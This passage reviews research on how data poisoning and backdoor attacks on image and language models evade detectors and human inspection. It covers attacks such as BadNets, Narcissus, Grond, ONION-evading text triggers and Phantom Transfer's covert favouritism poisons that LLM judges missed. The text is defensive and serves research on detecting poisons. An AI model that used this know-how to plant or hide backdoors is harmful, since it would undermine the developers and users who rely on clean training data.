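Frequency detectors need clean examples, and a curator may have to take them from the suspect dataset. In the Meta-Sift paper, Zeng and colleagues put a single BadNets poison among the 2021 detector's 100 reference pictures. Its detection rate fell from 99.95% to 3.11%, while deleting pictures at random would have caught 50%.

A result so far below chance suggests the detector had learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a clean picture. The original CIFAR-10 detector has about 292,000 adjustable parameters, so it could easily memorise an unusual pattern from a single example. The researchers tested only one trigger this way, and other triggers might do less damage.

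Keeping the reference set clean is difficult, even with human inspection. If 10% of a dataset were poisons with wrong labels and altered pixels, and inspectors made errors at the same rates as the professional labellers, there would be only a 27% chance that 100 pictures that passed inspection were all clean.

A curator could take the clean examples from a trusted public dataset instead. As the traffic-sign test showed, this can cause many false alarms if the two datasets differ.

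### Faint noise with a simple pattern

Some poisons add faint noise that makes a whole dataset useless for training, and there are several ways to compute this noise. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for what these methods have in common.

Researchers separated the poison noise from the pictures and gave each piece of noise the label of its picture. They then fitted a linear model to the noise. Such a model multiplies every pixel value by a weight for each class, adds up the results and chooses the class with the highest total. It correctly classified 91.5% of the noise from one poisoning method and 100% of the noise from each of the other four. When fitted to clean CIFAR-10 pictures, a linear model classified only 49.9% of them correctly. With only 3,072 weights per class, a linear model can't memorise 50,000 arbitrary examples, so the noise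 must follow a simple pattern within each class.

To test whether such a pattern is enough to ruin a dataset, Yu and colleagues generated noise that a linear model could separate by class. Generating it took a few seconds and required no pictures. The noise had a root-mean-square size of 6/255, or a PSNR of about 33 dB. A network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with this noise added classified 13.5% of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on clean data and 10% for guessing.

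"Invisible" can therefore be true of each picture but misleading about the dataset. Someone looking at one altered picture of a frog may see nothing unusual, and the next frog picture has different noise. But across thousands of pictures, the noise is a simpler predictor of the label than the frogs are, so the network learns the noise instead. Keeping the changes to each picture within a small pixel budget does not prevent them from forming a pattern across the dataset.

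Curators can't use this finding directly as a test. Yu and colleagues fitted their linear model to the noise alone, after scaling each image's noise to the same length. A curator usually doesn't have the original images to subtract, and the natural differences between images are much larger than the noise.

The result also doesn't extend to every kind of poison. Gradient matching alters only a small share of the training pictures to change the answer for one target, so its noise doesn't have to predict the class of every picture. Noise meant to ruin a whole dataset works only if almost every picture contains it. When Yu and colleagues poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10 with their artificial noise, the network still reached 86.3% accuracy, about the same as training on the clean 20% alone. If all the data is poisoned, the model's owner can see the damage by testing the model on clean pictures.

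### Poisons that appear after downscaling

An inspector may also see a different picture from the one the network receives. Networks usually take pictures of a fixed size, so training software shrinks larger ones first. Some common methods ignore most of the pixels. When simple bilinear scaling reduces a picture from 256 × 256 to 32 × 32 pixels, each new pixel replaces a block of 64 original pixels but depends on at most four of them. Changes to those few pixels can be hard to see in the large picture but determine what appears in the small one.

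Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used this effect to hide the 30% overlay from the Poison Frogs attack. The large pictures looked ordinary apart from faint noise, and the overlay appeared only after downscaling. Hiding it hardly reduced the attack's success rate.

The researchers tested two checks that shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. A clean picture comes back somewhat blurred, while a manipulated one may come back with different content. The histogram check counts how many pixels have each of 256 grey levels. If p and q are the lists of counts before and after, it calculates their cosine similarity:

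p · q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

A low value suggests tampering. The colour-scattering check instead records the average distance from the centre of the picture to the pixels of each grey level, and compares the resulting lists in the same way.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the histogram check caught 94.5% of the clean-label poisons and the colour-scattering check caught 48.2%. In a set of 50,000 pictures that includes 500 such poisons, the histogram check would flag about 473 poisons and 495 clean pictures.

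Neither check reliably found hidden backdoor patches, because a small patch hardly changes the statistics of a whole picture. When the researchers adapted the clean-label attack to keep the histograms similar, both checks caught far fewer of those poisons, and the attack remained almost as successful.

A more direct precaution is to inspect the pictures after downscaling, when the overlay is visible. Quiring and Rieck note that general defences against poisoning would also have to work on the downscaled pictures. Pixel budgets need to be measured on them too, since a change that is small in the full-size picture may be much larger in the version used for training.

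### Learning what a normal digit looks like

Smutny (2025) tested a check that learns the normal appearance of one class without examples of triggers. It uses the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), the part that learns to tell real pictures from artificial ones made by the network's generator. After training, the discriminator can score new pictures by how real they seem.

Smutny trained a separate discriminator for each digit in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, using 1,000 clean examples per digit. Each test used 2,000 images of one digit, half of them altered. The discriminators caught every altered image only when the perturbation reached 0.20 to 0.30, depending on the digit, and were not sensitive enough below 0.10.

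The usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, less than a sixth of 0.20. A change of 0.20 is 51 steps out of 255, which should be easy to see against a digit's plain background. The check was therefore fully reliable only for changes that a person would probably notice too.

The check also raised many false alarms. Smutny set the threshold at the average score of clean pictures, so if the scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of all clean pictures would fail. Smutny accepts false alarms in order to miss fewer poisons, and recommends the discriminators only as a first filter alongside other checks. Even for finding wrong labels, the discriminators were unreliable for some digits. The one for 4 gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to real 4s.

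## Whether the checks agree, and whether a poison can pass them all

A poison that passes one check may fail another. BppAttack's pictures look almost unaltered, but a frequency detector catches nearly all of them. Qi and colleagues built poisons that mix with clean data in feature space, but most of them have wrong labels that a labeller could notice. These results come from separate experiments with different networks and numbers of poisons, so we can't tell from them how closely the checks agree. That would require running several checks on the same attacks.

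### Ten backdoors measured in three places

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues did this for ten backdoor attacks on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used three network architectures, but their main results come from 76 ResNet18 models. Nine of the attacks have eight models each, covering two poisoning rates on each dataset. The tenth, DFBA, has only four, one per dataset, because it edits a trained model instead of poisoning data.

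The researchers used 16 measures to look for traces of poisoning in the image, the network's features and the network's weights. One of the image measures is the largest change to any colour value, which is what a pixel budget limits.

In feature space, one measure is the silhouette score. For each picture, let a be its average distance from the other pictures in its own group, clean or poisoned, and b its average distance from the pictures in the other group. The picture's score is

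(b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all pictures is close to 1 if the clean and poisoned pictures form two tight groups that are far apart, and close to 0 if they are mixed together.

One check of the weights calculates an upper limit on how much each channel can amplify a change in its input. Channels are the parts of a convolutional network that each respond to a particular pattern, and a backdoor that relies on a few very sensitive channels raises the highest of these limits. On CIFAR-10, the highest limit was 6.1 in a clean model, 6.6 with BadNets, and 17.8 with DFBA, which puts the whole backdoor into one channel per layer. Retraining with a new random seed typically changed the value by about 17%, so this measure alone would not expose BadNets.

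The researchers compared the attacks by ranking the models within each dataset and averaging the ranks over the measures for each place. In the table, 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 is the largest.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Some training data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Some training data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
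| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Some training data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Some training data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | Some training data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond (clean-label) | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | The finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Qi and colleagues designed the Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend attacks to avoid separation in feature space. DFST uses a style filter as its trigger.

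No attack had the smallest footprint in the image, the features and the weights. BppAttack had the smallest in the image but one of the largest in the weights. Adap-Patch had the smallest in the features, and Grond had the smallest in the weights.

Grond came closest to escaping notice on every check, with a worst score of 0.42. Xu and colleagues designed it to do this because earlier stealthy attacks had left traces in the weights. Grond's training limits how sensitive any one channel can become, which is almost exactly what the weight measure described above records, so its low score on that measure comes partly from optimising for the test.

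### What a correlation near zero means

A rank correlation shows how closely two measures' rankings of the same models match. It is +1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tajalli and colleagues calculated it for every pair of measures within each dataset and averaged the results. The last column of the table roughly converts the correlation into the chance that two measures agree on which of two backdoors has the larger footprint. The conversion assumes the values follow bell curves.

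| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Two image measures | +0.69 | 75% |
| Two feature measures | +0.61 | 72% |
| Two weight measures | +0.50 | 67% |
| Image and features | −0.09 | 47% |
| Image and weights | −0.28 | 41% |
| Features and weights | +0.42 | 64% |

An image measure and a feature measure agree about half the time, as expected by chance. If a paper shows only that its trigger is faint, readers learn almost nothing about whether the poisons stand out in feature space. Feature separation gives a little information about the weights, but not enough to replace measuring them.

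Tajalli and colleagues interpret the −0.28 as a trade-off, in which attacks that are harder to notice in the image tend to be easier to notice in the weights. The evidence for this is weak, because there are only ten attacks and models of the same attack share a trigger. When the researchers allowed for this by resampling whole attacks, the plausible range for the correlation between image and weights was −0.41 to +0.07. They were much more certain that measures agree better within one place, such as the image or the weights, than across places. The average correlation was 0.50 higher within a place, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.62.

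Part of the apparent trade-off may also come from the way one of the measures works. The clearest negative relation was between the sum of all pixel changes and a weight measure called TUP. For each channel, TUP is

(response to the trigger in the backdoored model ÷ response in a clean model) × the channel's sensitivity limit

A large trigger also disturbs a clean model. This increases the denominator, so the score can fall simply because the trigger is large.

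The study has no human raters, so its image scores can't show what people would notice. It also assumes that the evaluator knows the attack, since 15 of the 16 measures require either the trigger or a list of the poisoned pictures, and a curator has neither. The scores can show where a poison leaves evidence but not whether anyone would find it. The study covers only backdoors, so it doesn't test poisons without a trigger, such as those made by feature collision or gradient matching.

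The researchers ran ten real defences to find out whether they could use the footprints. Detectors that examine features tended to miss attacks with small feature footprints, and the results of methods that repair the network were more closely related to the weight measures. No measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

### Training poisons and test-time triggers

As a family, the clean-label attacks left large footprints in the image and small ones in the weights. The weight footprints are small plausibly because a clean-label trigger can strengthen patterns the network already associates with the class, so the backdoor needs few channels of its own. But the family has only two attacks, and its large image footprint comes mainly from Narcissus, at 0.89 against Grond's 0.42. Grond's attacker also controls the training, so only Narcissus fits the case of someone who adds poisoned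 pictures to another person's dataset.

Even for Narcissus, the size of the image footprint depends on whether the evaluator measures training or test images, because the attacker uses a faint trigger in the training data and one three times as strong at test time. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with Blend for comparison.

| Altered picture | Largest change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, training poison | 0.063 (16/255) | 24.2 dB | 0.82 |
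| Narcissus, test-time trigger | 0.188 (48/255) | 14.9 dB | 0.53 |
| Blend | 0.191 (49/255) | 21.0 dB | 0.78 |

A Narcissus training poison is closer to its original than a Blend picture is by all three measures, but at test time Narcissus is much further away by PSNR and SSIM.

The score of 0.89 evidently reflects the test-time trigger. On CIFAR-10, DFST changes a picture more than a Narcissus training poison does by all ten image measures, yet DFST's overall image score is slightly lower, at 0.86. Someone inspecting training data never sees the test-time trigger, so for them the 0.89 is misleadingly high. It is more relevant to someone who screens the inputs to a deployed model.

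The same distinction affects the feature measures. The researchers calculated the silhouette score from the training poisons, but the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance from test pictures with the trigger. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 (150 pictures) poisoned, Narcissus had a silhouette score of −0.007, compared with 0.276 for Blend, so its training poisons were thoroughly mixed with the clean pictures. Its distance on the test pictures was 1.90, close to Blend's 2.08. Narcissus succeeded 98.9% of the time, so its low silhouette score was not due to a failed backdoor.

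The number of poisons also mattered. With 5% of the data poisoned, which is half of the attacked class, the silhouette score for Narcissus rose to 0.491, almost the same as for BadNets.

### When a small footprint means a failed attack

A network that never learned a trigger should not respond to it. BppAttack succeeded 73.6% of the time on Imagenette with 5% of the data poisoned, and the distance between clean and triggered test pictures was 1.34. With 0.3% poisoned, the distance fell to 0.04, but this isn't evidence of stealth because the success rate also fell to 1%. Clean-label attacks also failed at the lower rate, with success rates of 13.6% for Narcissus and 1.8% for Grond.

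Chance can have the same effect. When the researchers trained WaNet models with five random seeds, the success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two models with weaker backdoors also had smaller footprints.

Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their ranking without the 25 models in which the attack succeeded less than 80% of the time. The same attacks still had the smallest footprints, but only one model each remained for Adap-Patch and Grond. The researchers retrained each of those two another 14 times. In every run, Adap-Patch had a lower silhouette score, and Grond a lower sensitivity limit, than any of 28 models with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BppAttack. The small footprints are therefore real, but they depend on the measure, since the values overlapped on some others.

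Among the 76 models, those whose features or weights showed the least trace of the attack tended to have lower attack success rates. Smaller changes to the image came with almost no such drop, and BppAttack and DFBA combined very small changes with success rates close to 100%. An attacker can make a trigger faint with little loss of success, so faintness is a poor guide to how hard the rest of the attack is to find.

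### Poisons that passed several filters

Most of the ten attacks were designed to be quiet in one place. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, instead designed poisons to get past five automatic filters. These filters discard examples that

- are far from the centre of their class,
- are far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres,
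- are far from their nearest neighbours,
- have a high training loss, or
- lie outside the main directions of variation in the data.

The researchers added 3% poison to each dataset, then ran every filter separately on the same poisoned data, removing 5% of each class. Even with the filter that limited the damage most, the error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks they tested got past the filters.

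One set of poisons can therefore pass several statistical checks. But these attackers had advantages that a clean-label attacker usually lacks. They could choose the labels, and they knew the test data and how the victim would train. The victim used a linear model, which is much easier to analyse than a neural network. The attackers also had a different aim, which was to raise the overall error rate, and an owner with clean test data could notice that increase.

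Koh and colleagues state that their poisons are not clean-label. A poisoned email in their tests is a list of word counts that may not correspond to any sentence a person would write, so a human reader might reject it even though it passes all five filters. They also note that clean-label poisons can look right to an expert but be statistical outliers.

The attacks also did less damage on images. The error rate rose from 1% to 8% for pictures of dogs and fish, and hardly changed for handwritten 1s and 7s, which are easy to separate. The loss filter became much more effective when the victim trained the spam classifier differently than the attacker expected. The other filters did not improve in the same way, probably because they don't depend on the trained model.

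### Auditing a model without its training data

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't filter its training data. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, designed a check for an auditor who has the model and some clean pictures but neither the poisons nor the trigger. The auditor briefly trains a small add-on to the network, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA, on examples of each class separately. If a backdoor already leads to a class, the change the adapter learns for it should be small and well aligned with the existing weights.

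At a high poisoning rate of 20%, the check identified the attacked class in 86.7% of models with wrong-label backdoors. With Narcissus on CIFAR-10, it identified the class for only one of four network architectures. An older detector, MM-BD, also identified it for one of the four, and another, K-Arm, for none. Guessing among ten classes would get at least one of four right about a third of the time, so none of the three detectors did clearly better than chance against Narcissus.

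Arazzi and Nocera then built three more detectors that assume nothing about the type of attack:

- **Trigger size.** The detector reconstructs a trigger for each class and looks for an unusually small one. Every class turned out to have a small trigger that worked about 96% of the time. The attacked class ranked sixth of ten on one network and ninth on another.
- **Unusual alignment.** The detector looks for a class whose adapter is aligned with the weights either unusually well or unusually badly. The attacked class had anomaly scores of 0.8 to 1.4, but a class in a clean model reached 2.08 by chance.
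- **Consistency.** The detector repeats the alignment test with different artificial inputs and averages the scores. The attacked class's score switched between positive and negative, so the average was close to zero.

The attack left a trace, but it was too weak for any of these detectors. On one network, Arazzi and Nocera tried removing a possible backdoor from each of four candidate classes. Removing it from the attacked class lowered attack success by 54 points, and removing it from the other three changed nothing. The attacked class was among the candidates for three of the four architectures.

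However, measuring attack success requires the trigger, which the auditor in this scenario doesn't have. A reconstructed trigger may not be a good substitute, since reconstruction produced a working trigger for every class. The removal test shows that the backdoor is tied to one class in the weights, but not that an ordinary auditor could identify that class.

An auditor who also has the training data is in a better position. Han and colleagues found that filtering the data with either SPECTRE or activation clustering greatly weakened Narcissus.

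### Failing one check and being undetectable

When a paper reports that SPECTRE missed its poisons, the result applies to one check, with particular features, settings and numbers of poisons. "Undetectable" is a claim about every possible check, so one successful detector disproves it, and it can't be proved by listing detectors that failed.

Adap-Blend is a good example. SPECTRE found only 7% of its poisons when Qi and colleagues tested the attack in 2022. In November 2026, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested a new detector on twelve attacks, including Adap-Blend. It starts with 30 trusted pictures from each class. For each training picture, it finds the weighted average of the trusted pictures from the same class that best matches its features, and subtracts that average:

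r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ

Here h is the picture's feature vector, the hⱼ are the feature vectors of the trusted pictures, and the weights αⱼ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The subtraction removes much of the natural variation that can hide poisons from a spectral check. The detector then looks for a direction in which the remainders r of many pictures in one class are shifted, and flags the pictures that lie furthest along it.

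On each of three datasets, the detector found more than 99.5% of the poisons, averaged over the attacks, and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean pictures. The CIFAR-10 test included all twelve attacks, so the detector must have found at least 94% of the poisons from each one, including Adap-Blend and four clean-label backdoors, to average that high.

The comparison with SPECTRE's 7% is not exact. Qi and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the data, while Yang and colleagues mostly used 1% or 5%, which makes the poisons easier to find. The new detector also needs pictures known to be clean, and it assumes that the attacker has chosen a single class. Narcissus was not among the twelve attacks, and the main test left out attacks that succeeded less than 80% of the time.

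*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* describes a backdoor attack that combines wrongly labelled poisons with a modest number of correctly labelled ones. The mix was much harder to detect than wrongly labelled poisons alone. Existing detectors were inadequate against it, but an improved version helped to catch it.

Using several different checks can make it harder for a poison to pass, but each check adds false alarms. If three checks each wrongly flag 2% of clean pictures and their mistakes are independent, a curator who discards everything flagged would lose about 2,900 of 50,000 clean pictures.

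### What a claim of stealth should report

Tajalli and colleagues recommend that researchers say where they claim an attack is stealthy, whether in the image, the features, the weights or its behaviour against a particular defence. Researchers who claim broad stealth should report at least one measure from each of the first three. They should also report the attack success rate, the accuracy on clean pictures, the poisoning rate and what the attacker controls, so that readers can recognise a failed attack.

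For the image, they suggest reporting both a pixel measure and a perceptual one, and stating whether the figures describe training poisons or test-time triggers. For the features, they suggest measuring how far clean and poisoned pictures separate overall. If the poisons come from several classes, a second measure should compare the poisons from each one with the attacked class. For the weights, researchers should measure both how strongly channels respond to the trigger and how much those channels can affect the output.

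They advise against a single combined score, because the measures record different things and an attacker could optimise for any fixed score. Disagreements between the measures can help show where the attack leaves evidence.

Under these rules, a claim that Narcissus is "stealthy" on CIFAR-10 would give specific results. With 150 poisons, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time and left accuracy on clean pictures at 94.7%, the same as for a clean model. No colour value changed by more than 16/255 in the training poisons or 48/255 at test time. The training poisons lay among the clean pictures in feature space, but the triggered test pictures were separate from them. The highest sensitivity limit in the weights was 6.9, compared with 6.1 in the clean model. Readers would still need a test with human viewers to know whether people would notice the poisons.

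## Stealth claims for poisoned text and image-text data

The limit of 16/255 on Narcissus's training poisons at least restricts how far each picture can depart from its original, but text has no equivalent limit. Readers can see every word in a sentence, and the number of changed words is a poor guide to the effect. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that inserting just the word "no" can completely change how people understand a sentence. A text poison therefore can't be invisible. To escape notice, it has to read fluently, fit in with the rest of the dataset and have a plausible label.

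Early text backdoors used a rare word as the trigger, as in "I really love cf this 3D movie". Most readers would notice "cf", even if they took it for a typing error. A syntax trigger is a sentence structure rather than a word. In an example from the review, the attacker rewrites "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Both versions are good English and contain no odd words. For a style trigger, the attacker rewrites text in a particular style, such as that of the Bible or of tweets.

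### How ONION looks for words that don't belong

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of m words with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the perplexity is

PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(−1/m)

If the model assigns each word in a text a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity is 50. Fluent text has a low perplexity, and a word that doesn't belong raises it.

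The best-known check based on this idea comes from *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020). It works as follows:

1. Compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole text with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019.
2. Remove each word in turn and compute the perplexity pᵢ of what is left.
3. Give word i the suspicion score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.
4. Delete every word whose score is above a threshold, and pass the remaining text to the classifier.

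Suppose the six ordinary words in the "cf" sentence each have a probability of 1/50, and "cf" has a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is then about 206. Removing "cf" lowers it to 50, so the word gets a score of 156. In a 100-word review with equally predictable words, removing "cf" would lower the perplexity only from 55 to 50. The same trigger is therefore harder to catch with a fixed threshold in a longer text.

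Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews, tweets and news articles, using five attacks that insert words or a sentence. It cut attack success by an average of 56 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean text by about one point. Qi and colleagues designed ONION to clean the inputs to a trained model, but a curator can also run it on training data.

In one test on film reviews, ONION deleted about 76% of the rare-word triggers. Only 56% of the words it deleted from poisoned reviews were triggers, but losing a few ordinary words did little harm. The attack succeeded every time the trigger stayed in and 18% of the time when ONION removed it, which is about twice the classifier's ordinary error rate of 9%.

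Deleting suspicious words removes less clean data than deleting whole texts. ONION flagged at least one word in 78% of the poisoned reviews but also in 29% of the clean ones, so discarding every flagged review would remove more than a quarter of the clean data.

### Triggers that perplexity misses

ONION was already weaker against an inserted sentence in the original tests, where it lowered attack success by an average of 38 points from nearly 100%. Each word in such a sentence fits the words around it, so removing one may make the text less fluent.

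By 2025, ONION was the most frequently tested defence in the 65 papers Fendley and colleagues reviewed, and nearly all the attacks remained effective against it. Some used several trigger words, so removing one made little difference to the perplexity. Others used natural sentences, or a syntax or style with no individual word to remove. However, most of these papers propose new attacks, and researchers have little reason to publish an attack that a well-known defence stops.

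*Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports that ONION missed many more poisoned texts than it found when the trigger preserved the structure of the sentence. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), an attack on news articles called CBA succeeded 26% to 50% of the time after ONION was applied, depending on the model, while a trigger based on emotional style still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

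A newer language model might measure fluency better than GPT-2, but that wouldn't help much against a poison that is fluent. Comparing texts with one another can help more. *BITE* (2022) describes an attack that spreads its trigger over several words. According to the review, a defence that deletes words strongly correlated with a label worked well against this attack.

### Stealth for the operator and for the user

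A trigger sentence that passes a perplexity check can still reveal the backdoor, because users may activate it by accident. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed two measures of stealth for text backdoors.

The detection success rate applies to people who screen the inputs. The check removes each word in turn, as ONION does, and flags the 10% of words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity. It succeeds if the trigger is among them. Yang and colleagues explain why rare words stand out by using a simple language model that predicts each word only from the one before. If a word w stands between words a and b, the perplexity after removing it is at most

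C × [TF(w) / p(a, b)]^(1/(m − 1)) × PPL^(m/(m − 1))

Here TF(w) is the frequency of w in the language model's training text, p(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur next to each other, and C is close to 1. If w is rare and its neighbours often occur next to each other, the fraction is tiny and the perplexity must fall. The exponent 1/(m − 1) weakens the effect in longer texts.

The false triggered rate measures how often part of the trigger sentence is enough to activate the backdoor. In one test, a full trigger sentence about watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend made the model give the attacker's label 96% of the time. The ordinary phrase "I have watched this movie with my friends" did so 94% of the time, compared with about 7% in a clean model.

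| Data | Rare word: detected | Sentence: detected | Sentence: falsely triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 99.96% | 0.04% | 64% |
| Amazon reviews | 99.5% | 0.02% | 55% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.3% | 0.01% | 72% |
| Twitter, toxic posts | 69.6% | 0% | 88% |
| Jigsaw, toxic comments | 70.4% | 1.2% | 99% |

Rare words were harder to find in the toxic-text data. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unusual swear words, which also have high suspicion scores. Length doesn't explain the difference, because Jigsaw comments are almost as long as Amazon reviews.

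The low detection rates for sentences result partly from the scoring rule, which requires the check to flag more than half of the trigger's words. A typical Twitter post in the data has 17 words. With a five-word trigger added, 10% of the text is about two words, but the check would need to flag three. Longer triggers make this harder, so the 0% for Twitter is almost inevitable. The scoring rule doesn't affect the false triggered rates, which show that a backdoored model can behave oddly with ordinary text even if its accuracy on a test set looks normal.

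### Do people agree with the labels?

Papers usually treat "clean-label" as a yes-or-no property. Fendley and colleagues propose measuring it by asking people to label the poisons and recording how often they disagree with the attacker's labels. The formula they print actually counts agreements, because it adds 1 whenever the two labels match. For n poisons, a disagreement rate that fits their description is

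HLD = 1 − (number of labels on which people and the attacker agree) / n

The human label disagreement (HLD) rate needs to be compared with the rate for clean data, since people also disagree with some genuine labels. It can also reveal when wrong labels make an attack more effective. In one set of experiments covered by the review, label-changing attacks reached 90% success with 0.145% of the data poisoned, while clean-label attacks needed 1.5%.

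The choice of raters matters because a high disagreement rate among careless raters is not evidence about the poisons. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) had seven crowd workers judge each text, all with excellent approval records. Their majority labels were only slightly better than chance, even for the clean examples. Local raters followed the instructions more carefully and gave more reliable results.

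Some earlier studies measured label agreement but did not make it a general standard. In *Kallima* (2022), five annotators labelled 60 shuffled texts for each trigger. They agreed with the labels of clean-label poisons far more often than with labels the attacker had changed. For *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), three annotators checked the labels of 300 poisons. In a separate test, they judged whether a person or a machine had written each of 40 poisons and 160 clean texts. This test is less useful when much of the clean data is also machine-written.

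### Seven people and ten text attacks

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) tested labels and visibility separately. Seven paid students, all native English speakers, judged film reviews from ten attacks.

The students first labelled 220 texts as positive, negative or unclear. They then compared 20 clean reviews with rewritten versions from every attack, rating how well each preserved the meaning and style. Finally, they picked out the texts that looked suspicious from pages with ten poisons and ten clean reviews in random order. The first two tasks and a practice round with explanations had prepared them for this.

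The table shows the results for five existing attacks and a range for five new ones, each of which uses a single style trait as its trigger. Label agreement is based on majority votes, and the share missed is based on individual votes.

| Trigger | People agreed with the label | Poisons missed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase about a 3D movie | 69% | 22% | 96% |
| Sentence structure | 18% | 38% | 81% |
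| Biblical style | 87% | 36% | 99.6% |
| Tweet style | 100% | 54% | 96% |
| Plain paraphrase | 100% | 94% | 11% |
| Single trait of style | 93% to 100% | 45% to 76% | 72% to 99.8% |

People disagreed with 7% of the labels on the original reviews and 82% of the labels on reviews rewritten by the syntax attack. The rewriting often lost the meaning. For example, a review that called a film a "routine, harmless diversion" became "If it's routine, it's not there." An attack can therefore start from correctly labelled reviews and still produce poisons with wrong labels, which may account for some of its success.

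Small differences in label agreement mean little, because the students labelled at most 20 texts from each attack and one text could change the result by five percentage points or more. The shares of poisoned texts missed are based on about 140 judgements per attack, but these came from only seven people looking at the same 20 texts.

The plain paraphrases were the hardest to spot, but they barely worked as a backdoor. Among the attacks that usually succeeded, the students missed between 22% and 76% of the poisons. You and Lowd plot the results for clean reviews but don't state the false alarm rate in the text. If the students flagged clean reviews about as often as plain paraphrases (6% of the time), d′ would be about 2.3 for the inserted phrase and 0.8 for the subtlest successful attack. Both are well above the 0.25 for professional labellers looking at correctly labelled image poisons.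 However, the students had far more preparation than the labellers, and half the texts they saw were poisons.

ParaScore, an automated measure that rates paraphrases, gave its highest score to the inserted phrase, the trigger people found most easily. Across the ten attacks, its correlation with the share of poisons that people missed is about −0.1, so it was almost useless for predicting what people would notice.

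All ten attacks also lowered the average perplexity of the reviews. Film-review snippets are often fragments, which are hard for language models to predict, and a rewrite can turn them into ordinary sentences. A filter that discarded the texts with the highest perplexity could therefore remove clean reviews and keep poisons. ONION avoids this mistake because it measures changes in perplexity within a text, but it still failed to stop the attacks that You and Lowd tested.

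### Fine-tuning data and language models as judges

Developers fine-tune language models on collections of instructions and answers, which may have no class labels to check. A curator can use another language model to find suspicious examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this approach and a filter for words with unusual frequencies.

Both methods caught every example of an ordinary poison with a fixed trigger word. They caught no more than 6% of examples of a subtler poison, which makes a model favour a particular person, country or belief that the training answers never openly mention. The word filter caught 4% to 5% of these examples, slightly more than the 3.6% of clean examples it wrongly flagged. The judge caught about 1% at most, although it wrongly flagged 7.8% of clean examples. The judge did little better when the researchers told it how the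 attack worked and what it promoted.

Filtering also had little effect on the trained models. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as a favourite in 50% of its answers after the researchers deleted a random tenth of a dataset promoting the country, and in 56% after the fully informed judge filtered the data. Having another model paraphrase every answer in the dataset lowered the figure only to 44%.

The judge failed partly because Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model to discard answers with detectable favouritism when they made the poisoned data. A different judge might catch what this one missed. The main tests also used datasets in which every example was poisoned, and the attack weakened when clean examples were mixed in. The results are therefore most relevant to someone who downloads an entire dataset from an attacker.

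The researchers thought the examples looked harmless but did not formally test this with human reviewers. Questioning the trained model revealed more. A judge found something odd in every evaluation of models with the standard attack, compared with 30% for a clean model, but it did much worse when the favouritism appeared only after a trigger. For preference data, the small audit of BadReward used pictures, so it can't show whether people would notice a poisoned comparison between two texts.

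### What Shadowcast asked people

Models that answer questions about pictures learn from pairs of images and text. A clean-label poison in this setting needs a picture that looks unaltered and text that describes it correctly. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) changes the pixels of a picture by up to 8/255 so that its features resemble those of a different subject, then pairs the picture with a caption that matches what people see. After training on 3,500 clean pairs and about 50 poisons, the model usually confused the two subjects.

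Xu and colleagues describe the poisons as "undetectable by human inspection", but they didn't ask anyone to find the poisoned pairs in the training data. In their human study, people rated how coherent the trained models' answers were and how well they fitted the picture. The participants also checked GPT-3.5's decisions about whether the attack had succeeded, and agreed with 99% of them.

The study therefore supports the claim that a poisoned model can give convincing answers. Its claim that the poisoned data passes inspection relies on the captions matching the images and on a limit on pixel changes. The surveys of test-time images showed that such a limit doesn't guarantee that people will miss the changes.

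### How TraceGuard compares image-text pairs

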